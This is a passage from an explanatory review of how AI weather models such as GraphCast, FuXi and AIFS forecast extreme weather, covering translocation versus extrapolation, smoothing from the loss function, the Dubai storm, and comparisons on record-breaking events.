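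These results are the basis for distinguishing extrapolation from translocation. FourCastNet failed to extrapolate from weaker events to stronger ones, but it could partly translocate, meaning it could apply what it had learned from strong events elsewhere. It was not obvious that a network could do this, because its inputs contain clues to location, such as the effects of mountains and coastlines, so it could have learned rules that hold only in one place.

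### The Dubai storm of April 2024

*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) looks for translocation in newer models and a real event, the Dubai storm. It measures rainfall over a 100 by 100 km box around the city. In ERA5, the rain on 16 April peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours, while the highest value there in the training data was 33 mm. GraphCast and AIFS both predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead, and GraphCast still predicted more than 40 mm eight days ahead. FuXi got the timing and place right, but its five-day forecast stayed below 33 mm, largely because it smooths out small-scale detail.

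These figures come from ERA5, and the rain on the ground was more intense in places. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier report 144 mm in 24 hours at Dubai Airport and 259.5 mm at the country's wettest station in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*. The difference is partly because a station measures rain at one point, while the 60 mm is an average over a large area. ERA5 is also known to represent rainfall poorly. But the storm still exceeded the local record in ERA5 by roughly enough to test the models, which could only have learned ERA5's version of rain.

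The storm was exceptional because the southerly wind and the humidity, neither unprecedented on its own, together carried more moisture northwards than at any time in the local training data. To find similar storms elsewhere, Sun and colleagues tracked low-pressure systems through ERA5 between 20 and 50 degrees north, excluded rain linked to tropical cyclones, and kept the storms from November to April that produced more than 60 mm in 12 hours. They found many, the strongest with 126 mm, and the average circulation in these storms closely resembled the one over Dubai. The Dubai storm was therefore well within the range of similar storms worldwide, even though it was a record for the region.

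The Dubai event was also unusually predictable, which Magnusson and colleagues attribute to the large-scale weather pattern driving it. From ten days ahead, the average of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble was at or above the highest value in ECMWF's past forecasts for that time of year. The signal appeared in AIFS one or two days later than in the ensemble. High predictability makes a single forecast less muted, so Dubai was a favourable case for GraphCast and AIFS. Elsewhere, GraphCast seriously underestimated the heaviest midlatitude rainfall even though its training data contained stronger examples, so suitable examples are not enough by themselves.

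### Did GraphCast learn from storms elsewhere?

The similar storms show that GraphCast could have learned from other regions, but not that it did. Settling this the same way as for cyclones would have meant removing those storms from the training data and training GraphCast from scratch, which Sun and colleagues considered too expensive. They used two cheaper tests instead.

The first concerned the receptive field, the part of the input that can influence a given output. They took the grid point near Dubai with the heaviest forecast rain, P, and calculated how much P would change if each input value X changed slightly:

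sensitivity = ∂P(Dubai, t + 6 h) / ∂X(location, t)

GraphCast's forecast depended mostly on conditions near Dubai but was also slightly sensitive to conditions all over the globe, in a pattern that matched the model's internal mesh. In AIFS, the sensitivity extended along a band of latitude. Much of this influence cannot be physical, since even the fastest jet-stream winds carry air only about 2,150 km in six hours. Sun and colleagues suggest that such wide receptive fields let a model learn from distant storms how to forecast rain in Dubai.

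A wide receptive field is weak evidence for translocation. The receptive field shows which parts of today's weather affect a forecast, whereas translocation depends on which past storms shaped the network's parameters. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a wide receptive field does not guarantee translocation, and they mention parameter sharing as another possible mechanism. GraphCast uses the same parameters in different regions, so an adjustment made after a storm in Florida also changes the forecasts for Dubai. The Lorenz-95 network shows that parameter sharing can allow translocation without a wide receptive field. Each of its filters covered only five neighbouring points, but whatever the network learned at one position on the circle applied at all the others.

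The second test provides much stronger evidence. Sun and colleagues trained GraphCast further on data from 2008 to 2017, in which they had capped the rainfall of similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 mm in 12 hours. They left the data for Dubai unchanged. GraphCast's forecast for April 2024 fell from more than 50 mm to just above 30 mm. The cap should have made little difference if the original forecast had come from weaker storms around Dubai.

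The model still predicted the circulation correctly. Its global accuracy over 72 other forecasts from 2024 hardly changed, and neither did its rainfall forecasts in the tropics, where the data had no cap. Sun and colleagues compared the altered model with the original GraphCast rather than a copy given the same extra training on uncapped data, but the stable results elsewhere make it unlikely that the extra training itself caused the drop.

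In the capping experiment, GraphCast was trained on strong storms with false rainfall values, whereas the noTC version of FourCastNet was trained without strong cyclones. Winds and humidity that should produce 60 mm or more were paired with a total of 30 mm, and the loss penalised GraphCast for predicting the true amount. Such training would lower the forecast for Dubai even if GraphCast could have extrapolated from weaker storms had the stronger ones been left out. The experiment is therefore good evidence that GraphCast's forecasts for Dubai depend on storms in other regions, but weaker evidence about whether the model can extrapolate. Sun and colleagues do not rule out that it can to some degree.

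### Evidence from newer models

The cleanest evidence against extrapolation thus comes from a model that is now four years old. Sun and colleagues expect newer models to have the same weakness, because they too learn to predict the next state from past examples and have no component designed for events missing from their training data. This is reasonable, but nobody seems to have tested it by retraining a newer global model from scratch. In October 2026, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* still listed removal experiments among the work needed to explain why learned models succeed or fail on extremes. Such experiments are expensive, and Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out in *SIAM News* that developers usually spend their computing budgets on improving forecasts rather than on finding out how the models work.

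*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a removal experiment on a different type of model, StormGen, which generates sequences of rainfall. Its developers withheld the 96 most extreme storm periods from training, including Hurricane Harvey, and had StormGen generate 32 versions of each from the storm's initial rainfall. They also gave the model a setting that specified an extreme storm. A weather forecast has no such setting, because the model has to predict whether a storm will become extreme. Success on this test would therefore not show that a global model can forecast an unprecedented storm.

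Other studies test newer models as released. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluates GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and Google's FGN on tropical cyclones and finds that the operational models improve on earlier cyclone forecasts in several respects. But these models were trained on decades of data that include strong cyclones, so forecasting other strong cyclones well does not require extrapolation.

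Learned models can produce values beyond the observed ones. *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023* (Risser, 2026) used a very large learned ensemble to simulate alternative versions of that summer. Some of the simulated heatwaves were hotter than anything observed in 2023, and over nearly a third of the world's land they were well outside the range of traditional forecasts. The simulations do not establish that these hotter heatwaves are realistic or that the model would forecast one correctly from a real starting state.

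Whether a model can extrapolate may also depend on the kind of event. The river-flow network that Watson described did well on floods far rarer than any in its training data. Heat may be easier than cyclones. Garg and colleagues examined forecasts of the 2021 heatwave in north-western North America, where temperatures were several standard deviations above normal, and found that AIFS's errors hardly grew with the size of the anomaly. But deserts regularly get hotter than that heatwave did, so AIFS may have relied on translocation. To test extrapolation for heat, researchers would have to remove comparable heatwaves from every region of the training data, as Sun and colleagues did with cyclones.

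## How much of the shortfall comes from rarity and how much from smoothing?

A network can underestimate an extreme event even when its training data contain stronger ones. Sun and colleagues examined the five heaviest rain events from midlatitude storms between 20 and 50 degrees north from 2020 to 2023, after GraphCast's training period. In ERA5, these storms dropped about 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. The strongest similar storm in the training data had dropped 126 mm, so GraphCast did not have to extrapolate. Yet its five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm.

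The training data may contain too few storms this strong, or GraphCast may have learned to smooth out heavy rain. More examples would fix only the first problem.

Some shortfall is expected anyway, because Sun and colleagues chose these storms for their extreme rain. If rain followed a bell curve, an ideal conditional-mean forecast that had a correlation of 0.7 with the outcome would predict only about half the observed anomaly. Rain does not follow a bell curve, so this is only a rough guide.

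### The double penalty

Suppose that a storm drops 60 mm on the middle cell in a row of five and leaves the other cells dry. The table compares three imperfect forecasts:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Total squared error | Total absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rain (mm) | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 | | |
| Storm one cell off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 7,200 | 120 |
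| No storm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3,600 | 60 |
| Storm spread out | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 2,400 | 80 |

The forecast with the misplaced storm has twice the squared error of the forecast with no storm, because it is wrong both in cell 3, where it missed the rain, and in cell 4, where it predicted rain that never fell. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. The spread-out storm has the lowest squared error of the three, although its peak is only a third of the real one.

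Now suppose the starting state shows a storm coming but leaves cells 2, 3 and 4 equally likely. A sharp storm in cell 3 has an expected squared error of 4,800, compared with 3,600 for no storm and 2,400 for the spread-out storm, which is the conditional mean in each cell. Under absolute error, the best forecast is no storm, because each cell will probably stay dry. FuXi minimises absolute error, so it may weaken rain whose position is uncertain even more than GraphCast does.

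The double penalty is harshest for small features. A forecast thunderstorm misplaced by 100 km may not overlap the real one at all, while a heatwave 2,000 km across with the same position error would still overlap almost entirely.

Uncertainty about wind direction has a similar effect. Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues (2025) point out in *FastNet* that models usually forecast wind as an eastward and a northward component, so a model can reduce its loss by forecasting a lower wind speed when the direction is uncertain. For example, if a 30 m/s wind is equally likely to blow from the south or the west, averaging the components gives a speed of only about 21 m/s.

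### Training over several forecast steps

GraphCast's training on chains of up to twelve six-hour steps adds to the smoothing. Over six hours a storm moves fairly predictably, so a forecast can keep most of the storm's detail. After three days the positions of small features are much less certain, and a forecast that smooths those features out has a lower loss. Because the same network makes every step, training on long chains teaches it to remove detail with each step.

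Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models*, tested the effect of multi-step training on a successor to FourCastNet. They trained versions on chains of 1 to 11 steps and scored each both on single forecasts and on an ensemble of nine forecasts started 12 hours apart. With longer chains, the error of single forecasts fell significantly, but the ensemble's CRPS improved much less and its members became more alike. Averaging an ensemble also lowers the error by removing variance, and much of the apparent gain from multi-step training probably came from the same effect. Google DeepMind dropped multi-step training when it developed GenCast.

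Multi-step training brings some real improvement. *Analyzing and Exploring Training Recipes for Large-Scale Transformer-Based Weather Prediction* (2024) reports that training on eight-step chains blurred the forecasts and narrowed the ensemble, but improved the ensemble's scores at every lead time. *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (2024) found that smoothing increased as training continued, most notably between two-day and three-day chains, but that the remaining fine detail matched the real weather better.

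### Spectral bias

A weather map can be broken down into patterns of different widths, as a sound can be broken down into pitches. The map's spectrum shows how much of its variation comes from each width. *Machine learning for climate physics and simulations* (2024) defines spectral bias as a neural network's tendency to capture some parts of the spectrum better than others. Weather models learn broad patterns well and fine ones poorly.

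Sun and colleagues attribute spectral bias to optimisation, the process that adjusts the network's parameters during training. The atmosphere adds to the problem because its fine patterns carry little energy. Dunstan and colleagues note that, for patterns between about 5,000 and 1,000 km wide, energy is roughly proportional to the cube of the width. A pattern half as wide has about an eighth of the energy, so errors in it barely change the loss. *Challenges of learning multi-scale dynamics with AI weather models* (2023) argues that more data, longer training or a bigger network would not remove spectral bias.

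Spectral bias limits what a network learns, while the double penalty changes which forecast scores best. Sun and colleagues treat them as essentially the same problem, but a network with no spectral bias would still smooth unpredictable detail if its training minimised squared error.

In *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025) followed temperature patterns about 400 km wide while a coarse version of GraphCast trained. The network quickly learned to smooth these patterns, then made them stronger again as it learned to predict them. At each stage, their strength closely tracked their correlation with the real patterns, the relationship that minimises squared error. The smoothing therefore came from the loss, while spectral bias may explain why the network was slow to learn the detail.

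Results from other training methods also suggest that networks can produce fine detail. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found little spectral bias in diffusion models, which generate possible outcomes instead of an average.

### FuXi's forecasts of the Dubai storm

FuXi's forecasts of the April 2024 Dubai storm are good evidence of smoothing. FuXi forecast 44 mm of rain one day ahead but only about 25 mm five days ahead, compared with 60 mm in ERA5. A lack of similar storms in the training data cannot by itself explain this drop, because the training data contained the same storms in both cases. The storm was also predictable five days ahead, as the GraphCast and AIFS forecasts showed, and FuXi got the circulation right.

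The one-day forecast was still 16 mm too low, and that remaining error is harder to explain. Smoothing over the first few steps, the absolute-error loss and a lack of strong examples could all have contributed.

Sun and colleagues also calculated the spectra of forecasts started on each day of April 2024. After only one day, both GraphCast and FuXi had too little fine detail in their rainfall, and FuXi had less than GraphCast. GraphCast's spectrum was only slightly worse by days five and ten, but FuXi's kept deteriorating, and by day ten even its large-scale rain patterns were too weak. The wind forecasts had the same problem to a lesser degree.

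GraphCast and FuXi also produced too few very high rainfall totals, especially in the tropics and at longer lead times, and FuXi's shortfall was much worse. FuXi's training may be part of the reason, since it covered up to 13 days for the last network in its chain, compared with three days for GraphCast. But that network handles only the longest lead times, so its training cannot explain the five-day Dubai forecast.

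*GraphCast Skill and Systematic Biases in Indian Summer Monsoon Forecasts* (2026) also finds strong smoothing in GraphCast's rainfall and much less in its surface wind, which depends more on large, predictable weather patterns.

### Changing only the loss

The best test of smoothing is to change the loss and keep the network and data the same. Subich and colleagues did this with GraphCast. For patterns of a given width, let A_f be their strength in the forecast, A_o their actual strength, and C the correlation between the two sets of patterns. The squared error is then

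(A_f − A_o)² + 2 · A_f · A_o · (1 − C)

The second term gets smaller when the forecast patterns get weaker, so a model can reduce its loss by smoothing. Subich and colleagues replaced A_f · A_o with the larger of the two squared strengths:

(A_f − A_o)² + 2 · max(A_f², A_o²) · (1 − C)

Suppose A_o is 1 and C is 0.6. A forecast at full strength has a squared error of 0.80, and weakening it to 0.6 lowers the error to 0.64. Under the new loss, the same change raises the penalty from 0.80 to 0.96, so training no longer favours smoothing.

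Subich and colleagues started from a released version of GraphCast and trained it further with the new loss, which took about 26 days on a single graphics processor. They used the same HRES-fc0 data that this version had already been trained on, so the extra training added no new storms. They also gave two other copies the same extra training, one with squared error and one with absolute error. Both copies' forecasts remained too smooth, so the extra training alone does not explain the improvement.

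The new loss function improved GraphCast's effective resolution, the finest scale at which its forecasts are realistic, from about 1,250 km to about 160 km. In the original five-day forecasts, patterns 1,250 km wide had lost a quarter of their energy, and finer patterns had lost more. The retrained model had no comparable loss of energy, and its 160 km limit instead marks the scale below which it had too much.

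The effect on extremes depended on the type of weather. The original model made the tropical cyclones of summer 2022 too weak, and the error grew with lead time. The retrained model kept them about as strong as in HRES-fc0, where they are already somewhat weaker than in best-track data. Its position errors were similar to the original model's.

Strong surface winds also became more realistic in five-day forecasts for North American weather stations. Again, the retrained model produced strong winds about as often as HRES-fc0, which still understated them. This comparison doesn't show whether the model predicted strong winds on the right days.

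Temperature extremes hardly changed, because the original model already produced them realistically. Subich and colleagues think this is because elevation, which the model receives as a fixed input, determines much of the fine detail in surface temperature. Rainfall forecasts got worse at short lead times and improved only slightly at long ones. The new loss treats weather as a sum of waves, which suits rain poorly because rain falls in isolated patches and cannot be negative.

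Dunstan and colleagues tested the same idea on FastNet, a model from the UK's Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute with a grid of about 100 km. The new loss improved the predicted peak winds of Hurricane Ian in 2022, but the predicted central pressure was still too high, probably because of the coarse grid. The benefit was much smaller across the strongest 0.5% of winds that year, where three-day forecast errors were very similar with either loss and both versions still tended to underpredict the wind. The new loss also raised average errors by a few percent.

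### Errors in the rainfall data

Part of the shortfall in real rainfall comes from ERA5. In *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model*, Schmitt, Delorme and colleagues (2026) retrained ECMWF's learned ensemble on satellite estimates of rainfall, keeping the same network design and loss. The original model produced daily totals above 50 mm about 30% as often as they occur in the satellite record, and the retrained model 68% as often. For totals above 100 mm, the retrained model's frequency was 38% of the satellite record's, and it produced no totals above 300 mm.

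The test favours the retrained model because that model was trained and scored on the same satellite product, which has its own errors. Still, the size of the change suggests that ERA5's rainfall is a major reason why learned models produce too little heavy rain. ERA5's rainfall cannot explain GraphCast's errors on the five storms, because Sun and colleagues compared those forecasts with ERA5 itself.

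### What each cause can explain

The evidence is clearest for tropical cyclones. Changing the loss removed most of GraphCast's weakness relative to HRES-fc0 without adding storms to its training data, so smoothing was the main cause there. In the FourCastNet experiments, every version used the same loss, and only the one trained without strong tropical cyclones failed badly. Smoothing therefore seems to explain most of the error when the training data include comparable storms, and missing examples seem to explain most of it when they do not.

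Either rarity or smoothing could hide the extreme rainfall in the Dubai storm. GraphCast's forecast fell by about 20 mm when Sun and colleagues capped the rainfall of similar storms elsewhere in its training data. FuXi's forecast was lower by a similar amount five days ahead than one day ahead, with no change in the training data. The two figures cannot be added together because they come from different models.

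Nobody has separated the effects of rarity and smoothing for the five heavy-rain events. The events show that GraphCast can badly underestimate storms within its training range, but such storms are both scarce in the data and hard to place five days ahead. One-day forecasts of the same storms would help separate the two effects, because the position of the rain is much more certain at that range. Retraining GraphCast with a loss that keeps rainfall sharp would be another useful test.

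There may be no exact split between rarity and smoothing, because rarity can itself cause smoothing. A network with few examples of a certain kind of storm will predict its details less well, and training on squared error then favours a weaker forecast. A loss that restores the storm's strength would make the forecast look more realistic without helping the network predict when or where such a storm will form. Subich and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that their model does better on weather unlike its training data.

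## For which kinds of extreme weather does the shortfall appear?

Smoothing should weaken a narrow band of rain more than a heatwave that covers half a continent, and published comparisons mostly fit that pattern. In their review of 73 studies, with lead times from hours to several weeks, Messori and colleagues found good agreement that learned models do better on temperature extremes, the tracks of tropical cyclones and the location of large weather systems. Physics-based models tend to do better on the intensity of an event. The table condenses the review's findings:

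| Hazard | Learned models usually better | Physics-based models usually better |
|---|---|---|
| Heat and cold | Tropics, summer heat, shorter lead times | High latitudes, many land areas at longer lead times |
| Wind | Average error in some regions | Peak winds in storms, strength of jets |
| Heavy rain | Location of the heaviest rain, and amounts in some fine-grid models | Single forecasts of the most extreme totals |
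| Atmospheric rivers | Error in moisture transport, position | Detection, size and strength |
| Tropical cyclones | Track | Intensity |

Most of this evidence concerns events with precedents in the training data. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), an early version of the study by Zhang and colleagues, notes that researchers often set the threshold for extreme weather at about the 95th percentile, so about one day in 20 counts as extreme.

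### Heat and cold

Learned models do best on temperature. At most lead times, GraphCast's forecasts of extreme heat and cold had a smaller share of false alarms and missed fewer events than HRES's. Olivetti and Messori (2024), in *Do data-driven models beat numerical models in forecasting weather extremes?*, tested GraphCast and Pangu-Weather on temperature and wind extremes around the world. Both had lower errors than HRES at short lead times but higher errors after five to seven days, as one would expect from smoothing.

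Which model is more useful can also depend on the user. Messori and colleagues describe a study of the economic value of AIFS and HRES forecasts of extreme temperature and wind. HRES predicted more of the extremes, so it was worth more to users for whom protection costs little compared with the potential damage. AIFS raised fewer false alarms, as one would expect of a muted forecast, and was worth more to users for whom protection is expensive.

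The June 2021 heatwave in north-western North America was a much harder test. Temperatures reached 49.6 °C, 4.6 °C above Canada's previous record, and more than 1,400 people died. Pasche, Wider and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Deep-Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events*, compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet. In forecasts made more than a week ahead, the learned models' errors during the three hottest days were up to about three times as large as in the ordinary summer of 2022, while HRES's errors were up to about twice as large. HRES had the smallest errors in forecasts up to 6.5 days ahead, an advantage it did not have in 2022. But GraphCast and Pangu-Weather were better at forecasting the sharp cooling afterwards.

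Pasche and colleagues suggest that the learned models may have had trouble extrapolating, though three days in one region are too little to establish this, and a newer model did better on the same event. *Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents a standard set of test cases from 2020 to 2024 and scores forecasts against observations where possible. AIFS was the only learned model to beat HRES on the heatwave's peak temperature at every lead time. No learned model beat HRES on the overnight low, which matters for health because people need cool nights to recover. McGovern and colleagues acknowledge that some recent models train on the whole of ERA5, so the heatwave may not have been new to every model.

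In the benchmark's freezes, all the learned models had difficulty predicting the lowest temperatures many days ahead. McGovern and colleagues attribute this to a warm bias or to low predictability.

### The High Plains cold front of December 2022

When a cold front crossed Wyoming and Colorado on 21 and 22 December 2022, the models' skill at forecasting its timing differed from their skill at forecasting its sharpness. *A big chill* (Schumacher, Mazurek and colleagues, 2025) reports that an instrument tower in Akron, Colorado, recorded a fall of 13.8 °C in ten seconds. Over 12 hours, the temperature fell by more than 34 °C.

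Three to four days ahead, learned models predicted the time and place of the front better than the operational physics-based models, which moved it too slowly. But the learned models did not show the extreme temperature contrast. High-resolution physics-based forecasts produced a sharp front, though weaker than the real one. A simulation on a 600-metre grid improved the front's structure but still moved it too slowly.

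Grid size explains some of the missing sharpness. A front moving at 15 metres per second takes about half an hour to cross a 28 km grid cell, so no model on such a grid could reproduce a ten-second drop. Schumacher and colleagues speculate that the learned models got the timing right because they had learned how fast such fronts usually move. If so, relying on typical behaviour may also have kept them from reproducing what was unusual about this front.

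### Wind and Storm Ciarán

A model can have a low average wind error and still forecast peak winds poorly. Over the South China Sea, Pangu-Weather had a lower average error than ECMWF's physics-based model, yet it made low-level jets, which are fast currents of air near the surface, too weak and too small. ECMWF's model made them too strong. In California, learned models did about as well as HRES against weather-station measurements, but a regional physics-based model with a finer grid was clearly more accurate.

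The error in peak wind can be large, as it was for Storm Ciarán, which killed at least 16 people in Europe in November 2023. *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?* (Charlton-Perez, Dacre and colleagues, 2023) compared forecasts of the storm from four learned models and HRES, all started from the same ECMWF analysis 48 hours before the winds peaked. All five forecast the track well. The learned models put the final central pressure between 951 and 955 hPa, compared with 954 hPa in the analysis.

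The winds were a different matter:

| Source | Peak wind at ten metres (m/s) |
|---|---|
| ECMWF analysis | 34 |
| HRES | 36 |
| Other physics-based forecasts | 30–40 |
| ERA5 | 30 |
| Four learned models | 25–26 |

Storm losses are often assumed to rise with the cube of the amount by which wind speed exceeds a threshold. Even without the threshold, a forecast of 26 m/s instead of 34 m/s implies less than half the damage.

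ERA5's weaker winds explain only part of this gap, since the learned models fell well short of ERA5 too. Grid size does not explain the rest, because physics-based forecasts on a grid like ERA5's did not have the same bias. Charlton-Perez and colleagues point to the shape of the pressure pattern. Wind speed depends on how steeply pressure changes with distance, so a forecast with the right pressure at a storm's centre can still have winds that are too weak if the pattern around it is slightly too smooth. The learned models also blurred the sharp front that wrapped around the storm's centre, and the strongest winds blew near that front.

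Even in forecasts made only a day ahead, the peak winds about a kilometre above the ground were 4 to 8 m/s weaker than the 48 to 50 m/s in ERA5. Ciarán set a November record for low pressure in England, but storms that develop in a similar way are common in winter, so a lack of precedents is unlikely to explain the errors.

### Heavy rain and the Henan flood

Fewer studies cover rain, and most are limited to a single region. In forecasts for Bangladesh one to three days ahead, GraphCast had the lowest average error and the highest correlation with observed rainfall. For extreme rain, however, it had a higher share of false alarms and a lower score for detecting events than the physics-based models from ECMWF and the United States.

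In July 2021, the Chinese city of Zhengzhou, in Henan province, received 201.9 mm of rain in one hour, a record for mainland China. Messori and colleagues describe a comparison of GraphCast, FuXi and HRES for this storm. Both learned models captured its large-scale causes, including a distant typhoon and the flow of moist air into the region. GraphCast placed the rain better than HRES, and in forecasts started a few days before the storm it also better predicted how the rain developed over time. Yet GraphCast underestimated the total even when the forecast started as the rain began, and HRES did better at that start time. The storm's position was much less uncertain by then, so that uncertainty is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall.

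A finer grid can help. *A regional high resolution AI weather model* (Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025) presents a learned model with a 6 km grid for western North America. According to Messori and colleagues, it captured extreme rain from atmospheric rivers better than ECMWF's physics-based model and the 31 km learned model it was developed from. It also competed well with a regional physics-based model. Learned models therefore do not inevitably make extremes too weak, although a fine-grid regional model needs suitable training data for its region.

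### Atmospheric rivers

An atmospheric river is a long, narrow corridor of moist air that can carry as much water as the Amazon. When it meets mountains or a storm system, it can cause severe floods. Meteorologists measure its strength by integrated vapour transport (IVT), which combines humidity q and wind V over the depth of the atmosphere:

IVT = (1/g) · | ∫ q V dp |

Here p is pressure and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Lam and colleagues found that GraphCast improved on HRES's forecasts of IVT along the North American coast by 25% at short lead times and 10% at longer ones.

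A lower error in IVT does not always mean better detection of the rivers themselves. Davis, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI models produce better atmospheric river forecasts than physics-based models?*, compared HRES with five learned models over the winter of 2023–24, using 152 ten-day forecasts from each. They counted a hit when the centre of a forecast river lay within 1,000 km of the centre of a river in ERA5, and calculated the critical success index:

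CSI = hits / ( hits + misses + false alarms )

Aurora had one of the two lowest average errors for total column water vapour, but was consistently among the worst models at detecting atmospheric rivers. HRES was among the best on hits, misses and false alarms, and only Pangu-Weather came close to it, after about five days of forecast time.

For example, suppose a slice across a river has IVT values of 100, 100, 400, 400, 400, 100 and 100, and a detection program looks for values above 250. A sharp forecast that puts the river one cell too far to the right has a root-mean-square error of about 160, but the program still finds a river of the correct width and strength. A smooth forecast of 100, 150, 240, 240, 240, 150 and 100 has a lower error, about 108, but the program finds no river.

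Calculating IVT from smoothed forecasts can weaken it further. For example, an atmospheric river might be equally likely to arrive or miss, with a humidity of 10 and a wind of 30 if it arrives, and a humidity of 4 and a wind of 10 if it misses. The average transport is then 170, but multiplying the average humidity of 7 by the average wind of 20 gives only 140. Other causes may also contribute. Davis and colleagues mention the learned models' coarser grids and a possible lack of training examples, and they found that GraphCast was consistently too dry.

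In the benchmark by McGovern and colleagues, by contrast, the learned models beat HRES in almost all comparisons of how well the forecast atmospheric river overlapped the one in ERA5. This benchmark scored selected events, whereas Davis and colleagues scored a whole winter, so only the winter test would count a false river on a quiet day. That can't fully explain the disagreement, because HRES also missed fewer rivers than the learned models in the winter test.

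How the models compare also depends on the program used to detect atmospheric rivers. Lopez-Marti, Olivetti and colleagues (2025), in *Can data-driven weather models accurately forecast atmospheric rivers?*, applied three programs to forecasts for 2020 from GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and HRES. No model was consistently best, but HRES did relatively better under the program with the strictest rules about shape. Under that program, the rivers in the learned models' ten-day forecasts covered up to 9% less area than those in ERA5, while under another they were slightly too large. Messori and colleagues add that many detection programs were designed for physics-based models and reanalyses, which may favour HRES.

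Swenson, Moore and Mahoney (2026), in *Atmospheric Rivers in Machine Learning Weather Models*, found that winter atmospheric rivers over the northern Pacific were slightly too weak and too small in GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. Vicens-Miquel, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Global Evaluation of AI and NWP Precipitation Forecasts During Atmospheric River Events*, compared rainfall forecasts with satellite estimates. GraphCast and AIFS scored about 0.61 out of 1 for the placement of heavy rain one day ahead, while two American physics-based forecasts scored 0.22 to 0.24. But the learned models predicted too much rain in the wettest places at short lead times and too little by day ten.

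The size of the gap in placement deserves some caution. Even one day ahead, the physics-based forecasts correlated with the satellite data at below 0.13, which is surprisingly low for operational models. One of the two physics-based forecasts was also an ensemble average, which is smooth, and the study did not include HRES.

### Tropical cyclones

Learned models released since FourCastNet also forecast a cyclone's track better than its intensity. FuXi forecast tracks better than HRES but intensity worse when researchers checked both against best-track records. For Hurricane Helene in 2024, three learned models matched the main American physics-based model on the track but forecast low-level winds that were too weak.

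Results at landfall are more mixed. McGovern and colleagues tested 98 cyclones that reached land. In the Western Hemisphere, the learned models mostly beat HRES on central pressure at landfall, though they did worse at longer lead times. In the Eastern Hemisphere, their wind speed errors were larger than HRES's throughout. Neither kind of model was consistently better at predicting where cyclones would make landfall, so a lower average track error does not guarantee a better forecast for a particular coast.

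### Why single cases mislead

How well a learned model appears to forecast an extreme event can depend heavily on which models are compared, as with the winter storm that hit Texas in February 2021. Pasche and colleagues found that GraphCast and Pangu-Weather forecast the wind chill substantially better than HRES. Another study in Messori and colleagues' review found that Aurora matched the American physics-based model one day ahead but did increasingly worse by day seven. The two studies compared different learned models with different physics-based models, so their results can both be right.

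Choosing cases because a disaster occurred also distorts the scores, because a model that predicted a disaster every day would never miss one. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. McGovern and colleagues therefore included days with marginal weather for some hazards. On days of severe thunderstorms, the learned models generally matched the area at risk better than HRES, but they also predicted too much risk on marginal days. For heat, all the learned models beat HRES on marginal days.

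The choice of events can also bias a comparison against muted forecasts, even ideal ones, and may bias it against HRES. Pasche and colleagues suggest that some events became disasters partly because operational forecasts were poor, in which case a list of disasters would include an unusually large number of poor HRES forecasts.

Most of the comparisons tested models that produce a single forecast, so they provide much less evidence about learned ensembles. In the few published studies of ensembles, GenCast beat the IFS ensemble on extreme heat, cold and wind, and another learned ensemble gave better probabilities than ECMWF's for a record heatwave in northern China in June 2023. Messori and colleagues caution that the models' own developers often ran such studies, and that none of the studies systematically tested record-breaking events.

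## Are physics-based models better at record-breaking weather?

The best-known test of models that give a single forecast favours physics-based models. In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a global comparison of forecasts of record-breaking heat, cold and wind. ECMWF's physics-based model, HRES, beat three leading learned models on all three kinds of record, although the learned models mostly beat it on ordinary weather. Zhang and colleagues concluded that learned models have a structural problem with extrapolation. Other researchers accept that the learned models' raw forecasts were too mild but dispute this explanation, because a model that estimates an average would do badly on this test even without such a problem.

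### How the test defines a record

Zhang and colleagues counted a temperature as a record if it was higher or lower than every ERA5 value for the same grid cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. They counted wind records the same way, but only for stronger winds. The thresholds stay fixed after 2017 because the models do not learn from later events. The test covers all land except Antarctica, where some of the learned models behaved strangely.

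The 2020 records, roughly 163,000 for heat, 33,000 for cold and 53,000 for wind, include those set in the Siberian heatwave early that year. Each record is for one grid cell at one time, so a single heatwave can produce thousands. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this clustering, which probably makes their confidence bands too narrow. They also repeated the comparison with only the largest exceedance per month at each grid point, and then with a moving 31-day window instead of calendar months, and HRES performed better both times.

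The learned models were GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. Pangu-Weather and FuXi were trained only on data up to 2017. The GraphCast version used for 2020 was trained on data up to 2019, so some of the events counted as records may have had precedents in its training data from 2018 and 2019.

Zhang and colleagues treat every record as extrapolation, since at least one value lies outside its past range at that place. But most of these records probably had precedents in other regions, so a model could forecast them by translocation alone.

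### HRES overtakes the learned models

Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times, and all three learned models forecast wind more accurately at nearly all of them. But for record-breaking events alone, HRES had the smallest errors for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest at short lead times and shrank after about five days.

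Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in data for 2018, though they had no FuXi forecasts for that year. The pattern also held across seasons and climate zones. The main sample contained few or no records in South America, South-East Asia and Australia, partly because it covered only two times of day. Including forecasts for two other times of day added records in those regions and gave the same ranking.

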